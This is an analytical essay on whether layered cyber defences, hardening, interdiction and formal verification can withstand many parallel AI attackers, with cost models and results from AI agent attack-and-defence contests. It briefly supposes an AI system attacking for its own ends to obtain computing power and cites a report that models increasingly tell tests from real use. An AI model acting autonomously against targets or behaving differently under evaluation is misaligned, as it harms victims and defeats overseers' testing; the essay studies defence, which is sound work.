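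The WannaCry attack of 2017 did far more damage than it earned. It locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. Murphy and Stone put the economic losses at more than $4 billion, while victims paid only about $250,000. Investigators attributed the attack to North Korea, but its purpose remains unclear. An attacker who wanted money would have had little reason to repeat it, but one who wanted disruption might have considered it a success.

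Attackers who aren't seeking money still have costs and preferences. Spies want particular secrets, which few organisations hold, and any attacker may fear retaliation. An AI system acting for itself might want computing power, which it could get directly with stolen keys instead of having to turn them into money.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contrasts criminals, who spread their attacks over poorly defended targets, with states that hardly care about the cost and attackers who want only disruption. Criminals carried out most known cyberattacks, and the financial system absorbed them without lasting damage. The paper argues that this record is weak evidence of what would happen in an attack on the shared systems everyone depends on, because criminals had good reasons to leave those systems alone.

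## Whether layered defences hold when attempts multiply

An attacker who pays a few dollars per attempt can afford to try the same target many times. But most targets have more than one barrier. Someone breaking into a company's network may have to get past a password, a firewall, antivirus software, limits on what each account can do, and staff who watch for unusual activity.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modelled one target with n such layers. Each layer fails against a given attempt with probability p, and an attempt succeeds only if every layer fails, which has probability pⁿ. The defences therefore stop all of N independent attempts with probability (1 − pⁿ)^N, and the chance of at least one breach is

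L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

When L is small, it is close to Npⁿ. The number of attempts that produces a given chance of a breach is then

N ≈ L/pⁿ.

Each extra layer multiplies this number by 1/p, so the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

In Lohn's main case, ten layers each fail 43 per cent of the time. All ten fail together about once in 4,600 attempts, so five attempts have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a breach, as Lohn calculates. More layers of the same quality can offset far more attempts:

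| Layers | Chance of a breach, 5 attempts (%) | Chance of a breach, 1,000 attempts (%) | Chance of a breach, 1 million attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 19 | 100 |
| 15 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 96 |
| 20 | under 0.001 | 0.005 | 4.6 |
| 25 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.07 |

Adding fifteen layers is enough to offset a rise from five attempts to a million. The defender could instead keep ten layers and improve each one until it fails only 13 per cent of the time. Lohn gives every layer the same strength, which is the worst case for the defender at a given average. For example, two layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time will both fail 18 per cent of the time, but if their failure rates are 20 and 66 per cent, both will fail only 13 per cent of the time.

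Finding 25 different defences may be difficult. Lohn acknowledges that each one may add expense, annoy users or slow their work, and that some systems, such as a web service open to the internet, have few layers.

The assumption that attempts are independent is pessimistic for today's automated attacks. A worm repeats the same technique everywhere, so a defence that stops it once will usually keep stopping it, however many attempts it makes. Lohn worries that AI could make each attempt different.

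### Layers that only slow attackers down

Layers can help by delaying attackers, even if none of them stops anybody. In Lohn's delay model, attackers eventually get past every layer, but the defender may detect them while they are doing so. If the defender detects intruders at a rate λ and a layer takes time τ to overcome, an attacker gets past it undetected with probability e^(−λτ), which replaces p in the earlier formula.

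If λτ is 1, detection takes on average as long as getting past one layer. In that case, 21 layers keep the chance of a breach below 0.1 per cent against a million attempts, and 35 layers do so against a trillion.

If AI speeds up both sides equally, λτ stays the same, but attackers can fit more attempts into the same period. Speeding up both sides a millionfold requires only about 14 more layers. A change in relative speed matters much more. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders do not, stopping the same million attempts takes 42 layers instead of 21. If attackers become ten times as fast, it takes 208.

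Lohn finds it hard to say which side AI will speed up more. Computers already scan networks automatically, and an attacker who sends a fraudulent email still has to wait for somebody to open it. Defenders can slow an attack by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking accounts after failed logins. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

### Attackers who learn

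Lohn also considers attackers who learn from their attempts. Once an attacker has beaten a layer, it can do so again every time, until the defender detects the attacker and repairs all the layers. If an attempt on a layer works with probability p, an attacker fails n(1 − p)/p times on average before beating all n layers. If each failure goes unnoticed with probability u, Lohn puts the chance of getting through undetected at

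u^(n(1 − p)/p).

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers of defence. Each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of beating a layer and a 5 per cent chance of detection. An attacker fails 285 times on average before beating all 15 layers, and the chance of 285 unnoticed failures is about 1 in 2.2 million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers breaches the defences is therefore 4.4 per cent, which agrees with Lohn's figure of less than 5 per cent.

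But this calculation treats every attacker as average, and the attackers most likely to get through are the lucky ones who need far fewer attempts. At each layer, success and detection are about equally likely to come first, so getting through 15 layers is like winning 15 coin tosses in a row. The correct probability is

[p/(1 − (1 − p)u)]ⁿ,

or about 1 in 22,000. Four or five of the 100,000 attackers should therefore succeed, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99 per cent.

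| Version of the example | Chance of a breach, Lohn's formula (%) | Chance of a breach, allowing for luck (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As Lohn gives it | 4.4 | 99 |
| 22 layers instead of 15 | 0.005 | 4.1 |
| 30 layers instead of 15 | under 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Detection rate of 10% instead of 5% | under 0.0001 | 1.2 |
| 40 attempts to beat a layer instead of 20 | under 0.0001 | 0.9 |

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Seven more layers bring the chance of a breach back below 5 per cent, and each tenfold increase in the number of attackers then requires only three or four more layers. However, once luck is included, doubling the number of layers works much better than doubling their difficulty or the detection rate, whereas under Lohn's formula the three appear about equally useful.

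### Shared discoveries and slow repairs

Lohn assumes that attackers keep what they learn to themselves, because defenders might be listening. That assumption is more plausible for rival criminals than for parallel copies of one AI system, whose operator can pass every discovery to all of them.

Suppose 100 copies attack the same 15 layers together, and once one copy beats a layer, all of them can get past it. If each copy makes one attempt per round, the chance that at least one beats the next layer in a given round is 99.4 per cent. Without repairs, the group would get through all 15 layers in 15 rounds 91 per cent of the time.

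The defender would also detect about five copies in every round. If each detection led to a full repair before the next round, as Lohn assumes, the group would keep starting over and almost never get past the first few layers. Sharing therefore does little harm if repairs are immediate, but is nearly decisive if they take longer than the attack. Lohn's calculation also leaves out a benefit to the defender, since a repair made after catching one attacker can shut out others who had found the same weakness.

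Attackers may also study the defences and find ways to weaken them. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models attackers whose spending on AI both strengthens their attacks and weakens the defender's AI tools. Suppose attacks succeed 50 per cent of the time without those tools and 10 per cent of the time with them. In Bono's formula, an attacker who halves the tools' effectiveness raises the success rate from 10 to 17 per cent. The more a defender relies on such tools, the more an attacker gains from learning to evade them, so p may rise as a defence spreads.

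### One flaw behind every layer

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. Two layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time both fail 1 per cent of the time if they are independent, but 10 per cent if the same flaw defeats both.

Suppose there is a probability r that attackers find a flaw that defeats every layer. The chance of a breach is then

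L = r + (1 − r)[1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N],

which can never be less than r. If r is 1 per cent and 1,000 attempts meet layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time, ten layers leave a 20 per cent chance of a breach and 15 layers leave 1.3 per cent. Further layers can remove almost none of the remaining risk.

The formula keeps r fixed, but more attempts may make attackers more likely to find the shared flaw. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding it, attackers making a million attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of finding it, regardless of the number of layers.

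Cryptography could be a source of shared flaws, because encrypted connections, remote logins and software updates may all depend on the same few algorithms. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), American security agencies confirmed that the discoveries affect some systems in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

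A mathematical weakness in the algorithm can affect every product that uses it, however carefully engineers built those products, so adding another such product would do little to lower r. The solution is to replace the algorithm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in them and urged organisations to switch faster. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

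The companies' disclosures don't give a value for r or show that these weaknesses would defeat all the layers at any real target, since staff might still notice an intruder who had broken the encryption.

A shared supplier creates a similar problem. Bono points out that when attackers compromise a supplier, as in the SolarWinds attack, the compromise passes automatically to its customers. Organisations that share warnings may catch what the intruders do next, but the warnings cannot undo the original breach.

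### When both sides look for flaws

Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded that when both sides invest more in finding flaws, the increase tends to help attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability s. The attacker finds 100s flaws on average, but the defender has found and patched a fraction s of these. The attacker is left with an average of

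100s(1 − s)

unpatched flaws. This is 9 when s is 0.1, 25 when s is 0.5, and 9 again when s is 0.9. Garfinkel and Dafoe's own formula gives the same figures. If there are F flaws and the attacker finds A of them while the defender finds D, the attacker keeps A(F − D)/F on average, as long as neither side has found them all.

At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws. When s is 0.1, the defender removes only one of the ten flaws the attacker finds. As s approaches 1, the defender finds nearly every flaw, leaving the attacker little to exploit.

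The average can understate the risk if one flaw is enough for a breach. When s is 0.9, the attacker holds nine flaws on average and is almost certain to hold at least one. The chance of holding at least one falls below half only when both sides find more than about 99.3 per cent of the flaws. The risk of a breach is lower in a layered system if an attacker needs several flaws to get through.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that the number of discoveries rises in proportion to effort, and that no new flaws appear. They find that the general pattern still holds when they relax the first two assumptions. If both sides use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better because it will patch more of the flaws the attacker finds.

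New flaws are a more serious difficulty, as Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, show. They assume that testing has at least a probability ε of finding each remaining flaw in every round, that every repair works, and that no later update undoes it. With F flaws at the start, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most

F(1 − ε)^t.

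If there are 1,000 flaws and ε is 5 per cent, the defender can be at least 95 per cent sure of having fixed them all after 194 rounds. But if new flaws keep appearing, the defender may eventually fix each one and still have at least one open at every moment.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern also requires that a defender who spends enough can cover every route of attack. They doubt that missile defence meets this condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. Four missiles in 100 get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, 40 in 1,000 get through, so the growth favours the attacker.

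Lohn's layers avoid this problem because each one can be used against every attempt, whereas the ship uses up its interceptors. But some computer defences are more like interceptors. If attacks increase tenfold and a company hires ten times as many analysts to check the alerts by hand, the number of attacks they miss may also increase tenfold.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 matches in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. In each 15-minute match, two teams had identical vulnerable computers. Each team used one copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to attack the other team's computer and another to defend its own.

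| Result | Share of the 46 teams (%) |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opposing computer | 28.3 |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3 |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9 |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 15.2 |

The defenders' advantage over the attackers was statistically significant only when patches that disrupted a service still counted as successes. Defending agents often made services unavailable by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. The 46 results were too few to rule out a sizeable advantage for either side under the stricter tests. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the 15-minute limit may have stopped some attacks before they finished.

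Later experiments used stronger models. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, sent an AI attacker into simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Depending on the network, the attacker achieved 41 to 100 per cent of its goals without a defender and 0 to 55 per cent against an AI defender. In a military scenario, it took over all 16 computers when there was no defender and none when there was one.

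Fast detection did not always stop the attacker. In a simulated company network, a small defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than a leading model did, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of 13 computers, the same number as with no defender. Lohn assumes full repair after each detection, which leaves out this kind of failure.

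*网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, describes a larger contest called CyberArena. Twelve AI models played 466 matches, each with three 20-minute rounds. They scored points for breaking into the opponent's services, protecting their own and keeping them working, so a defender could not win by shutting everything down.

Three of the models had each solved the same 30 tasks when nobody was defending. By the third round against active opponents, their success rates on those tasks had fallen to 52 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35 per cent for GLM-5.3. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models had to defend and attack at the same time, so it doesn't measure the effect of the defences alone.

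Speed made a large difference, as Lohn's delay model would predict. GPT-5.6 Sol typically installed its first patch after 2.3 minutes, compared with 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the other models. In one match against Claude Opus 4.8, it broke in after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service after 1.2. Opus found the same flaw and two variants, but waited to fix all three together and didn't install the patch until 18.9 minutes had passed.

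Repairs also often failed to keep attackers out. After losing a round, GPT-5.6 Sol lost the next one 44 per cent of the time, and the other models lost it 62 per cent of the time on average. New targets appeared in every round, so some of these losses came from new flaws rather than bad repairs.

Newer models are stronger attackers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK’s Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn’t Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's most difficult simulated network. Defenders can use the same models, but real organisations may not be able to act on the models' findings as quickly as the agents in CyberArena, which could install patches without approval. Most businesses in the UK government's survey had no policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

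## What hardening alone would cost against many AI attackers

A government could accept that AI will bring more attackers and rely only on hardening and recovery, without trying to reduce the number of attackers or what they can do. The cost of this resilience-only defence can be estimated from the earlier example of a single attack on one of 1,000 targets. As before, a successful attack does damage v = $1 billion, each unit of hardening costs c = $1 million per target, and x units at a target cut an attack's probability of success to e^(−x).

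### From one attack to a thousand

Now suppose that M parallel copies of an AI system attack at once, each striking a different target. This is still an illustration with invented numbers, so it shows how costs grow, not what any real country would pay. The defender's total cost is

cNx + Mve^(−x),

and the best level of hardening is

x = ln(Mv/cN).

| Parallel copies | Best spending on hardening ($bn) | Expected successes | Total cost ($bn) | Spending needed to cut expected successes to 0.001 ($bn) |
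|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1 | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 | 7.9 | 13.8 |

Against 1,000 copies, hardening cuts the defender's total cost from $1 trillion to $7.9 billion. Each tenfold increase in attackers adds only $2.3 billion, the price of 2.3 more units of hardening at every target. In every row of the table, the defender still expects one successful attack, because removing most of the remaining $1 billion of expected loss would cost more than it saved.

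Hardening stops being worthwhile at 1,000 targets when there is one attack, and at a million when there are 1,000 copies of the attacker. In the "security race", separate owners each spent 6.9 units, which was wasteful against a single attack because it pushed the attack onto somebody else. When every target faces its own attack, owners can't deflect it, and 6.9 units is exactly what a central defender would choose to spend on each target.

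### If each dollar buys less

These results depend heavily on the exponential curve, under which each unit of hardening removes 63 per cent of the remaining risk. Under the other curve used earlier, p = 1/(1 + x), halving a small risk requires roughly doubling the defender's total spending on hardening. The best level of hardening is then √(Mv/cN) − 1.

| Parallel copies | Best spending on hardening ($bn) | Expected successes | Total cost ($bn) | Spending needed to cut expected successes to 0.001 ($ trillion) |
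|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 10 | 19.0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 62.2 | 1,000 |

Against 1,000 copies, the best plan costs about eight times as much and still lets about 32 attacks through. Meeting the strict standard would cost $1,000 trillion, several times the world's yearly economic output.

The exponential curve is reasonable if a defender can keep buying independent layers of equal quality at the same price. The other curve may be more accurate if the defender buys the best measures first and then runs out of good ones. Without evidence on which curve is more accurate, nobody can say whether hardening alone is affordable.

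### Eight more layers on every target

Lohn found that a few more layers of defence can offset an enormous increase in attempted attacks on one target. Protecting many targets is more expensive because the defender has to add those layers to each one.

Suppose each layer fails 43 per cent of the time, as in Lohn's main case, and 1,000 copies each attack one of 1,000 targets. Keeping the expected number of breaches below 0.001 takes 17 layers per target. With a million copies and a million targets, it takes 25. Multiplying both numbers by a thousand therefore adds only about eight layers per target, but it raises the total number of layers from 17,000 to 25 million.

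A layer of this quality is equivalent to 0.84 units of hardening, so at $1 million a unit it would cost about $844,000. The total bill would rise from $14.3 billion to $21.1 trillion. Software is cheap to copy, so the price of a layer might fall as more targets used it, but somebody would still have to install and maintain it at each one.

### What stopping attackers is worth

Interdiction reduces M by stopping attackers before they strike. In the exponential case, cutting the number of copies from 1,000 to 100 lowers the defender's total cost from $7.9 billion to $5.6 billion, so the reduction is worth up to $2.3 billion. Under the other curve, the same reduction is worth $43 billion, because having fewer attackers is worth more when hardening is less effective.

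One arrest or account ban may stop many copies of an AI attacker. If 40 criminals each run 25 copies, stopping 36 of the criminals cuts the number of copies from 1,000 to 100. That reduction is worth $2.3 billion, or about $64 million per criminal stopped.

Interdiction is worth less if the defender has already paid for hardening. With 6.9 units already in place at every target, cutting the attackers to 100 saves only $0.9 billion in expected damage. The other $1.4 billion of its value comes from buying less hardening, which the defender can do only by relying on interdiction before building.

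Reliability matters for the same reason. Suppose a police operation has a 50 per cent chance of cutting the copies from 1,000 to 100 and otherwise achieves nothing. The defender must choose its hardening without knowing the outcome, and the operation is worth only $0.6 billion, about a quarter of the value of certain success. A filter that stops each copy with 90 per cent probability is worth the full $2.3 billion, because it reliably removes most of the attacks.

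Recovery works in the same way as interdiction in this model, because the best level of hardening depends on Mv, the number of attacks multiplied by the damage each can do. Backups that reduced the damage from every successful attack by 90 per cent would also be worth $2.3 billion. This is a point in favour of resilience, if backups can undo the damage.

### Making hardening cheaper

Cutting the price of hardening can help more than cutting the number of attackers by the same proportion. Against 1,000 copies, halving the price saves $3.6 billion, while halving the number of copies saves $0.7 billion. If AI cut the price tenfold, to $100,000 a unit, the total cost would be $1.02 billion, almost the same as with a single attacker at the old price. The price cut would therefore roughly offset a thousandfold increase in attackers.

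Under p = 1/(1 + x), the price would have to fall about 4,000-fold, to $250 a unit, to have the same effect.

AI could reduce this cost in several ways. Lohn suggests that it could investigate more security alerts, so that defenders could use more sensitive alarms without overwhelming their staff with false ones. It can also find and repair flaws in software that many targets share, which is a form of overarching protection. Suppose one fix costs $1 million to write and $10,000 to install at each of 1,000 targets. The total is $11 million, compared with $1 billion for adding one unit of hardening to each target separately. But the fix protects only the targets that install it, and installation costs still grow with the number of targets.

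### A flood of flaws to fix

In 2026, AI made software flaws much easier to find. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed flaws for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in one monthly update, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install fixes for flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. Many of the flaws had been there for years, so these figures do not mean that software became twice as dangerous.

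People still have to work out which reports describe real dangers. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what happened at curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026 after a flood of invented ones. Later reports were much better, but they rarely contained fixes, and many described bugs that didn't affect security. Each report takes hours or days to assess, although fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick.

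A pilot project by GitHub and Microsoft tried to do more of this work before contacting the software's maintainers. It reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that language models are now as good as almost any security researcher at finding flaws, and that both attackers and maintainers can run them. Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready therefore protects users less than it used to. Valsorda, who once led the security team for the Go programming language, thinks attackers probably also struggle to tell real flaws from false alarms.

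Preparing a fix can help attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Those clues may appear before most users can protect themselves, because open-source developers work in public.

Defenders can have very little time to install a fix. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) gives two examples from that year. Attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, which controls mobile devices' access to company systems, within 24 hours after a demonstration was published. They exploited one in LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models, within 36 hours. Sophos sells security products, and two cases do not show how quickly attackers usually act.

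Suppose users install a fix at random times, 14 days after its release on average. After 36 hours, 90 per cent of them would still be exposed. Reducing the average delay to one day would lower that share to 22 per cent, but about 223 out of 1,000 targets would still be exposed. Copies of an AI attacker could attack these in parallel, while a single attacker might have time to reach only a few.

Installing fixes faster also has risks. Hendrix and Faler report outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency in a single week of November 2026, which suggested that hurried repairs were breaking systems. A hospital or bank may reasonably test an update before installing it, even though the delay leaves it exposed for longer.

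### Proofs instead of patches

Another approach is to prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Ordinary tests try only some inputs, whereas this method, called formal verification, shows that the program meets a precise specification for every input the specification covers. Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

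Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing tests that feed programs unusual inputs to see if they crash. They restated what each test should show as a mathematical property. Claude then wrote a proof, and a program called Rocq checked it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

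OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. The method works on compiled programs, so developers don't have to rewrite existing software in a special language.

However, the guarantees cover only 239 test programs built from the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one type of processor running one task at a time, according to EconoTimes. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. OpenNET adds that they do not cover problems caused by several tasks running together, links to other code while a program runs, or faulty hardware.

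Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof is only as good as its specification and its model of the program. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the difficulty. Their company sells verification services, but the limits of Anthropic's proofs illustrate the point.

In the cost model, a proof can be good value because one proof serves every user of a library. Suppose 70 per cent of successful attacks relied on flaws that a proof ruled out, and the attackers had no alternative method. The proof would cut the success probability by 70 per cent at every target. Hardening 1,000 targets separately to get the same reduction would cost $1.2 billion. The proof would be worth less if attackers could switch to stolen passwords.

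*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests verifying small, widely used programs (under 200,000 lines) and making concrete plans to get users to adopt the verified versions. Those plans are essential because a proof doesn't protect anyone still running the old program.

### The case for relying on resilience

Lohn's result is the best mathematical argument for relying on strong defences, provided that layers fail independently and defenders repair them quickly. Under the exponential version of the cost model, a rich country could probably afford to protect many targets this way. Hardening also works against unidentified attackers, including those who run downloaded AI models that no company can switch off.

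*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) describes several advantages that AI gives defenders even if attackers have the same models. AI can respond to an intrusion at machine speed and monitor networks too large for human staff. Defenders can also share threat information and adopt the same tools, whereas attackers usually have to work in secret. Withers judged that AI had helped defenders more than attackers up to 2025, but that judgment predates the large AI-run campaigns of 2026.

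Resilience is also needed because attempts to limit attackers' capabilities may fail. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so companies may release a model without discovering what it can do. Most measures companies take to manage such risks are also voluntary.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. Better backups and faster repairs partly avoid this dilemma because they are useful whichever way the evidence turns out. But their report recommends no particular policy, and it treats societal resilience as one part of managing AI risk, alongside companies' own practices and technical safeguards. It therefore supports investing in resilience more clearly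 than it supports relying on resilience alone.

### The case against

Withers also gives an argument that defenders may fall behind. The best AI systems perform better when they run for longer, which costs more money. A defender may be unable to afford this for every part of its systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. If a thorough AI search costs $10,000 per target, a defender pays $10 million to search 1,000 targets, while an attacker pays $10,000 to search one.

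This advantage shrinks when parallel copies attack every target, because the attacker then also pays $10 million. Withers expects the problem to be greatest with well-funded attackers who choose their targets carefully. The price of a given level of AI capability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but that helps a defender less if attackers use the newest and most expensive models.

Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes than defenders can. An AI attacker's operator may lose little if the attack fails or damages the wrong computer, whereas a defender's faulty repair can stop a bank from working. The outages of November 2026 are consistent with this argument. Withers adds that large programs contain so many flaws that defenders may never finish repairing them unless developers fundamentally change how they write software. Cheap verification could be part of such a change.

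Withers still supports hardening, and recommends better cybersecurity and more research on defensive AI. Withers also recommends export controls and tighter security at AI companies, which could limit what attackers can obtain. Withers says the report gives more space to the risk of attackers gaining the advantage because the consequences would be serious, not because the evidence for it is stronger.

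Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue more generally against depending on detection and recovery. In their model, some harmful actions are irreversible and no review can stop them once they begin, so only prevention helps. They also argue that detection has to keep improving as attackers do, while removing a dangerous capability from a system protects it permanently.

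The first conclusion follows largely from the assumption that review comes too late. That assumption may not hold for a bank that delays large payments until a person approves them. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their numbers are illustrative and that nobody has yet fitted the model to real data.

Their argument about shared AI models applies more widely. If many organisations depend on the same model, one flaw can affect them all, so adding organisations does not spread the risk. In the cost illustration, a 1 per cent chance that a shared flaw opens every target would add $10 million to the expected loss from one attack, but almost $10 billion if 1,000 copies attacked in parallel. That is more than the $7.9 billion total cost of the best plan, and more hardening of the same kind would not reduce it.

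Nagaraj and Lee propose limiting dependence on any single model before anything goes wrong. This changes the defender's own systems without reducing the number of attackers, so it is compatible with a broad version of resilience.

### Attackers who grow and losses that last

The cost model fixes the number of attacks in advance, but each success may give attackers money, computing power or stolen passwords for further attacks. The attackers who exploited LiteLLM were looking for databases that held keys to AI services.

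Suppose ten copies attack first, and each success pays for 20 more attacks. The best plan from earlier buys 2.3 units of hardening per target, which leaves each attack a 10 per cent chance of success. The first ten attacks then produce one success on average, which pays for 20 more attacks. Those produce two successes on average, which pay for 40 more, so the expected number of attacks doubles each round.

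To stop this growth, the defender must keep the success probability below 1 in 20, which takes at least three units of hardening per target. If attackers can return to the same targets, the best plan is 3.7 units per target, which raises the total cost from $3.3 billion to $4.2 billion. With 1,000 initial copies, the best plan already holds the success probability to 0.1 per cent, so growth increases the number of attacks by only about 2 per cent. A defender who prepares for a few attackers may therefore be more vulnerable to growth than one who prepares for many. Cancelling stolen keys quickly would also help, because it reduces what each success is worth to the attackers.

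The model also measures every loss in money, so $1 billion of damage is as acceptable as $1 billion of spending. This may be reasonable for a damaged factory, but not if one successful attack could release a deadly virus or destroy records that nobody can recreate. Backups and compensation cannot reduce such losses, but interdiction can.

With 1,000 copies, the cheapest plan has a 63 per cent chance of allowing at least one success. The strict standard reduces this to 0.1 per cent, but if such an attack came every year, the chance of at least one success in a century would be 9.5 per cent. Reducing the risk over the century to 1 per cent would cost $16.1 billion in hardening on the exponential curve, ignoring upkeep, and $10,000 trillion on the other curve.
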